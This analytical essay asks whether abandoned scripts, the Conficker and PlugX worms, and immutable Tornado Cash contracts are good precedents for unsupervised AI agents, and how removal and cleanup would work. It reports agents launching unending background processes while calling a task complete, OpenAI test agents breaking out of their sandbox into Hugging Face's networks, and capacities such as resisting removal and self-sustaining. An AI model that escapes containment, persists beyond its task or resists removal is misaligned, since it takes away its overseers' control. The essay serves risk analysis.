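# Abandoned scripts, worms and smart contracts as precedents for unsupervised AI agents, and where the comparison fails

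## What is being compared, and how to test the comparison

Software often keeps running after it is abandoned, meaning that no person or organisation directs it or answers for it. Scheduled jobs run on company servers long after the people who wrote them changed employers, and computer worms keep spreading when nobody gives them orders. Writers on artificial intelligence use these cases to predict what an AI agent, a program that relies on a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, would do with no human in charge, and how anyone could remove it. The Lawfare podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024) covers the Morris worm of 1988, debris in orbit and blockchains. In it Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worried about programs whose "momentum is inertial, and whoever got it started might be long gone". *Self-Sovereign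 Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites early malware, networks of infected computers and blockchain systems to make a narrower point, that programs that are hard to stop can matter a good deal even while they are rare.

The comparison may make agents seem easier to remove than they are, because most old software never looked for ways around obstacles. It may also make them seem more durable than they are, because that software was cheap to run and agents are not.

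### A nightly script, and an agent in its place

Suppose an employee at a small firm writes a script that runs on a rented server. At two each morning the script logs in to a supplier's website, downloads the day's prices and emails a table of them to the sales team. The employee then leaves, and nobody else knows the script exists. The sales team has stopped opening the emails, but the script still sends one every night.

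Anything a program needs in order to run is a dependency, and this script has four: the rented server that hosts it, the payment card that the hosting company charges each month, the credential that lets it log in, and the supplier's price page, in the layout the script expects. The work ends when any one of them lapses. If the card expires, the hosting company sends reminders to an address nobody reads and then shuts the server down. If the supplier closes the account, the login fails at two in the morning, and again the next night. If the supplier redesigns the page, the script looks for a table that has moved. (Strictly, only the loss of the server stops the script from running. After a failed login it still starts every night, does nothing useful, and costs the firm the same rent.)

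The employee is not one of the four dependencies, so the script keeps running after they leave, until the first dependency lapses. A company card that the accounts department renews without question could keep the server up for years.

The script has fixed logic because its author set all its possible actions when writing it. An adaptive agent could be given the same job, server and accounts. It is a language model with tools that chooses its next step from what it observes and can try another way when one fails. On an ordinary night nobody would notice the difference. On the night the login fails, the agent receives the error message and can respond in ways nobody wrote down beforehand. It might email the former employee, search the server's files for another password, find the same prices on a different site, or register a new account in the firm's name. If the hosting company's reminders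 reach a mailbox the agent can open, it can read those too.

Some evidence on whether an agent would do any of this comes from a live trial with a similar set-up. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran around the clock on rented virtual machines, with email accounts and freedom to execute commands, while twenty researchers tested them for two weeks. The agents could also act without a human message, through a check-in every thirty minutes and through scheduled jobs. One agent, asked to keep a timestamp in a file current and watch it, started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. Another got an email service working over several hours by researching providers and correcting its own wrong assumptions. Far more often, the agents got stuck and asked a human for detailed instructions, even when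 their owners had told them to act on their own.

Those results probably understate what agents can do now. The scheduled jobs were buggy for much of the trial, which Shapira and her co-authors acknowledge may explain part of the passivity, and the models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5) date from around the start of 2026. Still, the habit of asking matters once an agent is abandoned, because an agent that waits for an answer from someone who has left ends up in much the same position as an abandoned script.

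### Four capacities

Four capacities could let the agent outlast the script.

- Obtaining resources: getting money, computing, accounts or access that nobody gave it.
- Replacing a lost dependency: putting another host, credential or data source in the place of one that has lapsed.
- Changing method after failure: reaching the same result by a different route when a step fails.
- Acting against removal: doing something that makes cleanup harder, where cleanup means finding and removing abandoned software or cutting off what it needs. Hiding, copying itself elsewhere and restoring deleted files would all count.

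An agent can have one of these capacities without the others. An agent that finds a spare password on its own server has replaced a dependency without obtaining anything new. An agent with a full wallet but no way to open an account at a second hosting company cannot replace its host. Each capacity needs evidence of both capability (what the system can do when told to) and propensity (what it tends to do unprompted). Qu and colleagues use a similar list, of operational independence, resource autonomy, persistence and adaptive capability, to define an agent that sustains itself with no human taking part. Their definition requires all four at once, so it describes an end state, and most real cases have one or two.

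A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without anyone having to start it on the new machine. Robert Tappan Morris wrote the Morris worm when the internet was still a small professional community, and it spread through Unix machines much further than he intended. As Zittrain and colleagues recount, experts ran nearly all those machines, so removing it was easy enough. A worm's logic is normally fixed, but it obtains resources very well because every infected machine is a host that somebody else pays for. Its author can also build in some defences against removal, but a worm such as Conficker, whose authors stopped directing it, cannot devise a defence they never thought of.

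A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. It runs when someone sends it a transaction. Some smart contracts are immutable, meaning that no one can change or delete them, not even the people who wrote them. Parts of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash work this way. An immutable contract has none of the four capacities. It does nothing to prevent its removal, but it is still very hard to remove because, as Zittrain points out, stopping it would mean turning off the whole blockchain.

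A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that runs it in a loop. The model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The software gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or something else stops it.

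This design makes the agent flexible, but it also adds a fifth dependency, the model, to the script's four. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can close the account. If it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, the agent needs a machine powerful enough to run it. Either way, every step costs money. In *on the loose*, an essay in his AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball treats this running cost as the only limit on endless self-copying that is intrinsic to AI. He writes that people will have to build most other limits. By itself, the dependency on a model makes the agent more fragile than the script it replaced.

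### When a lesson carries over

An argument by analogy says that if two things are alike in certain respects and one has some further feature, the other probably has it too. But any two things are alike in some respect, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for separating the good inferences from the bad.

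Looking for deeper resemblance helps only a little. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across two sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A worm and an agent can therefore be worth comparing even when their code has nothing in common. But shared relations can be worthless as evidence. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do.

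In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to test an analogy. She put the two things in a two-column table, where each row pairs similar properties and each column shows how one thing's properties are connected. She required that some of the similarities be observable, that the connections within each column be causal, and that the two things not differ in anything essential. Her standard example of failure is the theory that treated heat as a fluid. The theory was fruitful for a long time, but conservation is essential to how fluids flow, so in Hesse's view the analogy stopped being acceptable once physicists found that heat is not conserved.

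Hesse's conditions are somewhat too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning because lightning shared a dozen properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points, but the analogy was still good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that Hesse judged what was essential without considering the conclusion being drawn, although a difference that undermines one inference may not affect another. This second objection is more relevant to software.

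Paul Bartha's 2010 book repairs this by first asking what links the shared features to the conclusion in the known case. The features that provide the link are critical and the rest are secondary. According to *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran's review of the book, the conclusion is plausible if the two cases share at least one critical feature and are not known to differ in any. Easwaran worried for much of the book that this rule requires very little. It does, but it also establishes little, because "plausible" means worth investigating, and an analogy on its own never amounts to proof. In the long argument over life on Mars, for example, the planet's lack of an atmosphere and liquid water counted heavily against the comparison with Earth until researchers learned that Mars had both several billion years ago. The cold turned out to be a secondary difference, since organisms live in Antarctic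 ice.

A lesson from old software carries over to AI agents only if the agents share the feature that produced it. If they lack that feature, the comparison no longer supports the lesson, but that doesn't make the opposite true, because an agent may stop or persist for other reasons. If nobody knows whether they have the feature, the lesson is a guess that still needs checking.

### "It will stop when the bill goes unpaid"

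The nightly script suggests a comforting lesson about payment. Set out in Hesse's two columns, the comparison looks like this.

| | Nightly script | Agent with the same accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company charges a card each month | Yes | Yes |
| The hosting company cuts off customers who do not pay | Yes | Yes |
| Possible response to a failed payment | None | Open-ended: ask someone, look for another host or another payer |
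| Money of its own | None | None, unless someone supplies it or the agent earns it |
| Result | Stops | Stops, unless it finds another host or payer in time |

An abandoned script stops running because its hosting company cuts off customers who do not pay, and the script cannot find someone else to pay. The company would cut off an AI agent for the same reason, so the comparison depends on whether the agent can obtain resources and replace its host.

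The lesson holds for an agent that runs entirely on the accounts of its operator, meaning whoever runs the system and can stop it. Qu and colleagues call such an agent "Level 1" and describe ending it as trivial, since stopping the process or revoking the credentials is enough. It may stop even sooner than the lesson suggests, because someone has to pay for the model as well as the server. The lesson is weaker for an agent that controls money, but there is little evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their costs. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of complete freelance projects on which the best agents succeeded about 2.5% of the time. Newer models have surely improved on that, though finishing a project doesn't guarantee a profit.

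Unpaid bills also stop fewer kinds of program than the script example suggests, even among programs with fixed logic. A worm runs on machines that other people pay for, and the senders of transactions pay for a smart contract's work. A person can pay in advance, too. Zittrain imagines someone buying ten years of computing at once, as one can reserve an internet address for ten years. He values recurring payment because it forces somebody to stay in touch with the program and leaves a trail back to that person. Prepayment removes that regular contact and lets the program keep running. An agent that got onto other people's machines could, like a worm, keep running even if its own bill went unpaid.

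### Abandoned, disobedient, released

"No human in charge" covers three situations. An agent may be abandoned, as scripts sometimes are. It may disobey an operator who is trying to control it. Or someone may release it intending that nobody be able to call it back.

The evidence on abandonment comes mostly from old software, which is plentiful and well documented but had fixed logic. The agents that Shapira and her co-authors left in endless loops are a closer precedent, although their owners could be reached by message.

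More recent evidence of disobedience comes from laboratory tests and incidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human's knowledge or approval. Hyperdimensional calls these agents rogue but not sovereign. Their weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's own computers throughout, so somebody could always have cut the power. The agents neither copied themselves nor tried to get computing power elsewhere. An incident like this is good evidence about whether agents change method after failure, but it is little evidence about whether they can survive without an operator, because the operator was paying for everything.

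The evidence on deliberate release is mainly testimony about intentions. Ball writes that he has met people, some of them well-resourced, who told him they plan to release swarms of self-sustaining agents, as performance art or because they believe computation can never be unsafe. This is one writer's report of private conversations. Qu and colleagues point to existing partial attempts, including Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and expect more from developers who want profit or an open-ended experiment. A designer who wants an agent to last can equip it at the start with money, spare hosts and a reason to resist removal, whereas a forgotten agent would have to get these for itself.

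A released agent can also become an abandoned one. In Zittrain's example, someone puts $500 into a program that harasses an enemy wherever that person's name appears online, then later forgets the grudge while the program keeps running.

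## Conficker and PlugX: worms whose authors left

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, had active authors for about five months. During that time they released a new version every few weeks, often one that got around something defenders had just done. The new versions stopped after April 2009, but the worm kept spreading for more than a year and a half, and in 2014 the same code was still running on close to a million computers. Its history therefore shows fairly clearly what an abandoned worm can do by itself and what it needs people for.

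### How Conficker spread and took orders

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw in a Windows networking service. The service failed to check the length of the requests it received, so the excess from an overlong request spilled into neighbouring memory. If an attacker wrote that excess carefully, the computer would run it as a program without the user clicking on anything. Conficker's first version, A, came out on 21 November and used this flaw to spread from one computer to the next. The patch closed that route, but many people never installed it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

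Version B, released on 29 December, could also spread through USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords such as "123456". Many people copied their files to a USB drive, cleaned the computer, and then reinfected it by plugging the drive back in.

Conficker's authors also wanted to send orders to the infected computers, which required a command server that those computers could contact. Older malicious programs usually carried a short list of fixed server addresses, and defenders could block them all. Conficker calculated the addresses instead. Each day, every infected computer generated the same 250 domain names (the names people type to reach a website), spread over .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, and tried to reach them every three hours. The authors could run the same calculation, register one of the day's names and point it to their server.

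Researchers soon worked out the calculation and could then predict each day's names, just as the authors could. But the defenders had to take all 250 names every day for as long as the worm existed, while the authors needed only one.

A small company called Support Intelligence began registering about 500 domain names a day across Conficker's versions, using its own money. It pointed them at sinkholes, which are servers run by defenders that receive the calls infected machines make to their former command server. A sinkhole keeps those machines away from the worm's authors and records the address of each one that calls. Piscitello (2010) recounts these events in *Conficker Summary and Review*, a report for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. At the end of January 2009, Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help paying for the registrations. On 3 February,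 the companies that run the five domain endings met researchers, Microsoft and the FBI in Atlanta and agreed to block the names themselves. Microsoft announced the alliance on 12 February and offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the authors' conviction. The alliance's members came to call it the Conficker Working Group.

Defenders had recently seen what happens when they stop blocking a network of infected computers. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye registered domain names before the people behind Srizbi, a large network of computers that sent spam, could register them. FireEye ran out of money for this after about two weeks, and Srizbi's authors took their network back.

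### Each adaptation came from the authors

| Version | First seen | What the authors changed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Spread through the Windows flaw; 250 names a day under five endings |
| B | 29 December 2008 | USB drives and weak passwords; eight endings; switched off common antivirus programs |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | A way to load new code without visiting one of the day's names |
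| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000 names a day under about 110 endings; infected computers pass updates to each other |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Installed a spam program and fake antivirus software, then removed itself on 3 May, leaving C behind |

Most of these changes responded to defenders' actions. Version A fetched a file from an outside website to work out where a computer was. Researchers cut off access to the file, so the authors built a copy of it into version B. They also followed the technical literature closely, and B used a cryptographic method called MD6 that its inventors had published only ten weeks earlier. B++ appeared four days after Microsoft announced the alliance. Analysts at the research institute SRI International, whom Piscitello quotes, called version C "a direct retort" to the blocking of names for A and B.

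Version C was by far the hardest to contain. The Working Group had less than three weeks to win the cooperation of registries in more than 100 countries, some of which refused to block domain names without a court order. Piscitello concluded that blocking names "does not scale", because each new domain ending added another organisation that could make a mistake. The group still blocked most of C's names, but two slips in March 2009 let the worm's authors reach part of the network and, according to the Rendon Group, upgrade nearly a million computers to C.

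None of this ingenuity was in the copies of the worm. A copy that could not reach its authors could not find a way round the obstacle. It tried that day's names, failed, and tried the next day's. A better method reached it only after people had studied the obstacle, written new code and delivered it, and the delivery usually went through the channel that the Working Group was blocking. So blocking the names did more than prevent the authors from ordering an attack, because it also cut most copies off from new behaviour. (Version C's direct exchange between computers was meant to escape this. Some members of the group thought the 50,000 names were a decoy to keep them busy.)

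Even the worm's defences against removal relied on lists written in advance. Researchers at the Honeynet Project documented that versions B and C blocked connections to certain network addresses belonging to security companies. Version C checked once a second for programs with particular names and shut them down. It also disabled the Windows mode that people use for repairs and deleted the saved settings that would have let them undo the infection. These measures worked well against the tools its authors knew about. The Honeynet researchers then wrote a removal tool and a "vaccination" tool that prevented reinfection by A, B and C, and no author released a new version to counter either.

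It is unclear why the authors stopped. Version E had earned somebody money, since close to a million people bought the fake antivirus software at $50 to $100 a copy, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with that business. Several experts interviewed by the Rendon Group suspected that the publicity had scared the authors off. The Working Group's members saw keeping control from the authors as their biggest success and failing to clean the infected computers as their biggest failure.

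### Measuring the cleanup

The sinkholes kept recording calls, which gave researchers a rare view of a worm with nobody in charge. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, USENIX Security 2015) used logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to study whether national cleanup centres, which several governments and industry groups had set up to help people remove infections, made any difference. Most data on infected computers reflect both the attackers' and the defenders' efforts, so it is hard to tell which caused a rise or a fall. Conficker's attackers had gone and the patch had been out for years, so a fall in calls mostly meant cleanup.

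Sinkholes record internet addresses, which are a poor count of computers. In Germany a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, so one computer might appear as seven over a week, while a Dutch subscriber could keep the same address for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the average number of different addresses per hour, since most computers keep the same address for that long. This misses computers that are switched off, but it does so fairly consistently, and the researchers cared more about rates of change than totals. They divided the result by each country's number of broadband subscribers. They left out India, where providers put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the data had gaps lasting months, leaving 62 countries.

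The numbers had a similar shape in nearly every country, with fast growth, a plateau and a long decline. The researchers described it with two formulas joined at the peak:

- Before the peak: bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))
- From the peak onward: bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

Here bots(t) is the number of infected computers at time t, relative to subscribers. In the growth formula, K is the ceiling set by the supply of vulnerable computers, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the time when the curve reaches half of K. Growth is quick at first and slows as the worm runs out of computers to infect. In the decline formula, t_P is the time of the peak, H is its height, and γ (gamma) is the decay rate. A constant γ means that the same percentage of the remaining infections disappears in each period.

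Asghari and colleagues also tried the standard epidemic models and rejected them. Those models assume, among other things, that a recovered computer stays recovered, but some companies reinfected themselves repeatedly. The simpler pair of curves fitted well, with R² (the share of the variation a model accounts for) between 0.95 and 1 in all 62 countries.

The peaks clustered around the last weeks of 2010, roughly twenty months after the last new version. So the worm kept gaining ground long after anyone was developing it, and it stopped gaining when it had reached most of the computers it could infect. The arrests of 2011 cannot explain the decline, which had already begun. (Version C, which reached computers as an upgrade to earlier versions, had a different fate. It fell from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 by December, while the cruder A and B held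 steady at around six million.)

The median decay rate was 0.009 a week. The half-life, the time in which half the infections disappear, follows from setting the decay term equal to one half:

e^(−0.009 × t) = 0.5, so t = 0.693 / 0.009 ≈ 77 weeks

At a decay rate of 0.009 a week, the number of Conficker infections halves in about a year and a half. Over one year it falls by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%, which is the figure Asghari and colleagues give. A fall to 1% of the starting number takes 4.605 / 0.009, or about 512 weeks, nearly ten years. The annual fall ranged from 23% in the slowest countries to over 50% in the fastest.

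The same rate gives a rough check on the study's main figure. About 195 weeks passed between the end of 2010 and September 2014, so about 17% of infections should have remained (e^(−0.009 × 195) ≈ 0.17). If about six million addresses were infected near the peak, that would leave about a million, and the researchers found nearly a million. The agreement is partly luck, because the two counts used different methods.

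Later counts suggest that the decline slowed further in its final stretch. DomainTools, which sells domain name data, reported over 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the worm first appeared, close to what the median rate predicts. That rate would have left roughly 100,000 by 2019, but a short popular article from Purdue cyberTAP, a university training programme, gives about 500,000 infections for that year without showing how they were counted. If that figure is even roughly right, the decline slowed, which would make sense because people who clean or replace their computers promptly drop out first and leave the ones who never do.

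### What the cleanup centres achieved

The national centres in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands collected data on infected computers and passed it to internet providers so that they could warn their customers. The centres also offered removal tools and sometimes a telephone line. Asghari and colleagues expected infections in these countries to grow more slowly, peak lower and, above all, decay faster, but found no clear sign of any of these effects. A test comparing decay rates between countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

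With so few centres to compare, this test could easily miss a modest benefit. Germany's centre also opened only in 2010, and its staff told the researchers that much of the German response to Conficker came earlier. But a lack of reach or data doesn't explain the result. The centres worked mainly through internet providers, whose networks held most of the infections in these countries in 2010 (89% in Germany and 72% in the Netherlands). Participants in both countries said they had sent the Conficker data on to the providers. The providers may have ignored it because it seemed reasonable to put off dealing with a worm that nobody controlled.

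That view was probably wrong. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker logs with those from a sinkhole for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous network of infected computers. About 15% of the addresses in the GameoverZeus logs also appeared in Conficker's. This figure may be too high because addresses get reassigned. A day-by-day comparison gave 6%, which is still a lot when each infection affected only a small percentage of subscribers. A computer that had carried Conficker for years was usually open to other attacks as well.

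A country's level of digital development and its rate of unlicensed software mattered more than the centres did. Together they accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infections per vulnerable computer. Other things equal, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low rates. People who run unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, which delivered both the patch and Microsoft's removal tool.

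In many countries the worm disappeared more slowly than the versions of Windows it infected. People with infected computers were apparently less likely than the average owner to buy a new one. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. Finland, where authorities and providers had run a system of warnings and cleanup since 2005, had low infection rates for years.

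### PlugX: a worm for sale at seven dollars

Conficker's authors protected their network against rivals. An infected computer accepted new code only if it carried a digital signature, which presumably only the authors could produce. A stranger who registered one of the day's domain names could see infected computers connecting but could not easily control them. This kept other criminals out, but it also meant that the Working Group could not simply send the worm a command to delete itself.

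PlugX had no such protection. It is a family of programs for spying on computers and controlling them remotely. The FBI has observed it since at least 2012, according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant. The Justice Department says the Chinese government paid a hacking group known as Mustang Panda to develop the version discussed here. In 2020 somebody gave that version the ability to copy itself to USB drives. The worm moved a drive's contents into a hidden folder and put a shortcut in their place. Clicking the shortcut showed the user the usual files but also infected the computer, which then infected other drives plugged into it. The worm also copied certain files from the computer onto those drives, probably so that the operators could extract documents from computers with no internet connection.

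The worm spread much further than a spying operation needs. According to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*, the French security company Sekoia thinks the operators probably abandoned their command server because it could not manage so many infected machines. The infections continued without them. In March 2023, Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, written for the security firm Sophos, described outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria, where all the copies contacted the same IP address.

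In September 2023, two Sekoia researchers, Aimé and Meslay, checked the address and found nothing there. They took it over for $7, as they explained in their conference talk *Unplugging PlugX* (2024). The Record reported that they had expected a few thousand victims, but they received about a thousand requests a second. Over six months, more than 2.5 million different IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted the sinkhole, with between 90,000 and 100,000 doing so on any one day.

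The daily figure is the better guide to the size of the problem, because over six months a single computer can show up under dozens of addresses. The same effect made Germany look so badly infected in the Conficker logs. Some news reports nevertheless took the larger figure to mean 2.5 million infected computers. Aimé and Meslay called the network "essentially a small botnet", a botnet being a group of infected computers under common control. The botnet was also nearly four years old.

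PlugX's command traffic used weak encryption. Part of the key was the same in every copy of the worm, where anyone could read it, and the server supplied the rest. The infected computers did not check who was running the server, so whoever held its address could send them commands, including one to run a new program. Anyone able to intercept the traffic could do the same. Sekoia happened to get the address first, but a criminal could have bought the same access for the $7 it paid. Aimé and Meslay warned that "a dead botnet might not be truly dead" and said the same method had worked in other cases.

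### One command to delete it, and no right to send it

PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete itself. Sekoia now controlled the server, so it could remove the worm from any infected computer by sending the same single reply. The command did not clean USB drives, so an infected drive left in a drawer could bring the worm back when someone next used it.

Aimé and Meslay also developed a more thorough method, a small program that cleaned the computer and any infected drive plugged into it, then put the user's files back where they belonged. It needed six replies instead of one. It also meant running new code on strangers' computers and rearranging the contents of strangers' drives, and it missed any drive that was not plugged in at the time. They wrote that the worm's method of spreading made it "nearly unstoppable".

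Sekoia did not send either on its own initiative. Deleting something from a computer without its owner's permission can be an offence even if the owner would be grateful, and the computers were in more than 170 countries with different laws. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the company left the decision to national response teams, police forces and cybersecurity authorities. Aimé and Meslay proposed "sovereign disinfection", under which each country would decide about the networks on its own territory and the sinkhole would delete the malware.

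The Paris public prosecutor opened an investigation. According to Security Affairs, the French operation began on 18 July 2024, and partner countries received the removal method through Europol, the European Union's police agency. SC Media's *Joint France, Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections* reported that about a hundred victims in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria had been disinfected by the end of the month. Sekoia took a week to build a website where officials could select networks in their country for cleaning. The campaign mostly used the simple deletion command because it interfered least.

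Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the PlugX sinkhole's records, 22 showed interest in removing the worm, and ten went ahead. The sinkhole sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly eleven per address. Several computers may have shared an address, or the same computer may have been reinfected from a drive. The published totals are not detailed enough to tell which.

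The United States treated deleting PlugX from a computer as a search, which needs a judge's permission. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41(b)(6), which the Justice Department quotes in the papers for another FBI operation, lets a judge in certain cases authorise remote access to computers outside the judge's own district. From August 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The FBI first tested the command to confirm that it worked, did not affect the computers' legitimate functions and collected no content from them. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. The owners typically did not know their computers were infected, and the FBI told them about the deletion through their internet providers. The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers* reports that the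 court let the department delay public disclosure until January.

Nobody has published the share of American infections that the operation removed. *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an FBI figure of at least 45,000 US addresses that had contacted the command server since September 2023. Because the 45,000 are addresses and the 4,258 are computers, comparing them doesn't show that nine in ten infections escaped. The operation may have reached most of the computers that were still contacting the server.

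### Which lessons depend on fixed logic

The two worms support three lessons about abandoned software, and the lessons depend on different things.

Abandoned software on other people's computers disappears slowly. Conficker lasted mostly because the owners of infected computers did not know about the infection or did not care, and nobody else had the authority or the incentive to clean the computers for them. If anything, the worm's fixed logic shortened its life, because it could infect only older versions of Windows and had to fade as those versions did. An adaptive agent could in principle have followed its victims to their new computers.

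The lesson, however, depends on owners not noticing the program, which may not hold for an agent. The Rendon Group noted that Conficker used little processing power and bandwidth, so owners had nothing to notice. An agent running its own model on a home computer would be much easier to notice. Small scripts that an agent leaves behind resemble Conficker much more closely than the agent does.

Cleanup was also easier because every copy shared a weak point, and this lesson does depend on the worms' fixed logic. Each copy of the PlugX worm had the command address written into it and could not look for another, so one $7 purchase gave control of every copy that used that address. (The worm had three other known command servers, whose status Aimé and Meslay could not establish.) Conficker's daily names were harder to block but just as predictable. Researchers read in version C's code that it would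 start using its larger list on 1 April 2009, and they had weeks to prepare. Nobody can predict in the same way what an adaptive agent will do when its usual server stops answering. It might do nothing, or it might find another server. Replacing a lost dependency is one of the four capacities that separate an agent from a script. Agents that all rely on one company's model still share a weak point, but only as long as they cannot switch to another.

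Finally, nobody was working against the defenders during the long cleanup. Until April 2009, Conficker's makers answered each successful countermeasure within a few weeks. After that, the same measures kept working for years because nobody updated the worm to get around them. PlugX is an even clearer case because the people behind it were still active. Whitsell (2025), of Google's threat intelligence group, described a March 2025 campaign against diplomats in which hackers with links to China used another version of PlugX. But once Sekoia held the USB worm's address, its makers could no longer send it new instructions, and the same deletion command worked throughout the cleanup.

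This lesson depends more than the other two on the worm's logic being fixed. Once a worm's authors leave, nothing in the system can study a countermeasure and devise a response. An adaptive agent has some of that ability itself, so its operator's departure would not end the contest in the same way. Neither worm offers evidence on whether an agent would use that ability to resist removal. The worms do show how quickly a contested cleanup can go wrong. In March 2009, two slips by the Working Group were enough for Conficker's authors to upgrade nearly a million computers.

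## Tornado Cash: contracts that no one can switch off

PlugX contained a command that deleted it, so the authorities needed only permission to send that command. Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that hides who is paying whom, has no such command. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or delete the main contracts. When the US government sanctioned those contracts two years later, it could threaten their users, but nobody could turn the contracts off.

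### How a contract becomes immutable

Ethereum has its own currency, ether, and two kinds of account. A person controls the first kind with a private key, which works like a password. The second kind is a smart contract, which has a public address that anyone can send transactions to. If somebody still manages a contract and can change it, Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, calls it mutable. (Don Willett is the judge who wrote the appeal court's opinion on the Tornado Cash sanctions.)

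Developers usually keep control of a contract in one of two ways. They can write functions that respond only to a particular account, so that whoever holds that account's key, the administrator key, can pause the contract or change its fees. Or they can leave an upgrade path. Users then call a small contract that only stores the address of a second one, which contains the real instructions, and the administrator can replace that address with the address of a newer version. A contract with neither an administrator key nor an upgrade path is immutable. Developers can write it that way from the start, or they can later transfer the administrator's role permanently to an address for which nobody has a key.

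Tornado Cash's developers, who included Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, uploaded their first contracts in 2019 and at first could update the ones that held users' money. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in what the developers called a trusted setup ceremony. Such a ceremony produces the numbers that a cryptographic system uses to check proofs. Each participant mixes in a random secret, and nobody can forge a proof as long as at least one participant destroys their secret. The developers then gave up their control, and at least twenty contracts became immutable.

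Even an immutable contract could be changed if enough of the people who run Ethereum's computers agreed to install software that treated it differently. They did something like this in 2016 to reverse a large theft from an investment fund built out of smart contracts, and a minority who objected kept the old ledger going as a separate currency. No such majority has formed against Tornado Cash.

### One deposit and one withdrawal

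Every ordinary payment on Ethereum publicly records the sender's address, the recipient's address and the amount. Suppose someone wants to move 100 ether from their usual account to a new one without leaving a link between them. The steps are:

1. Software on the user's computer picks two random numbers, k and r, and computes C = H(k, r). H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse.
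2. The user sends 100 ether to the contract that handles deposits of exactly that size, along with C. The contract checks the amount and adds C to a public list.
3. Later, the new account sends the contract H(k) and a mathematical proof that the sender knows the two numbers behind one of the entries on the list. The proof does not reveal which entry.
4. The contract checks the proof, checks that nobody has used this H(k) before, records it, and pays 100 ether to the new account.

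The check on H(k) stops anyone from withdrawing the same deposit twice, because the same k always gives the same result. Willett's opinion calls the user's secret a password, which is a fair simplification. Whoever has the secret can withdraw the money, and nobody can reset the secret if the user loses it.

The contract is called a pool because it holds many people's deposits together. If only one person has used it, an observer can easily match the withdrawal to the deposit. If five people have each deposited 100 ether, an observer with no other information has a one-in-five chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. The pool therefore needs other users to be useful, although it would still pay out if there were only one.

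Every transaction costs a "gas" fee, which pays the network for its work, and a new account has no ether to pay it with. If the user tops up the new account from the old one, that transfer links the two again. Tornado Cash therefore lets third parties called relayers submit the withdrawal and pay the gas, then take that cost and their own charge out of the money withdrawn. In one of Willett's illustrations, the gas costs 1 ether and the relayer charges 2, so 97 of the 100 ether withdrawn reach the user. Real fees are far smaller. The relayer can't steal the rest, because the contract will pay it only to the address the user chose.

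The pool does nothing between the deposit and the withdrawal. The nightly script had a timer that started it at two each morning, but a smart contract cannot start itself. In Willett's words, it "begins working only when prompted" by a deposit or a withdrawal. If nobody called the pool for ten years, the 100 ether would still be there and the password would still work. The pool also has no bills of its own, because its callers pay for each call.

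### What the sanctions reached

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions blacklist, which barred Americans from dealing with it without a licence. OFAC (2022) listed Tornado Cash as a single "entity" and gave its website and contract addresses as identifying details. According to Willett, the listing covered 37 contracts, at least twenty of them immutable. In November OFAC replaced the listing with one that had 53 addresses.

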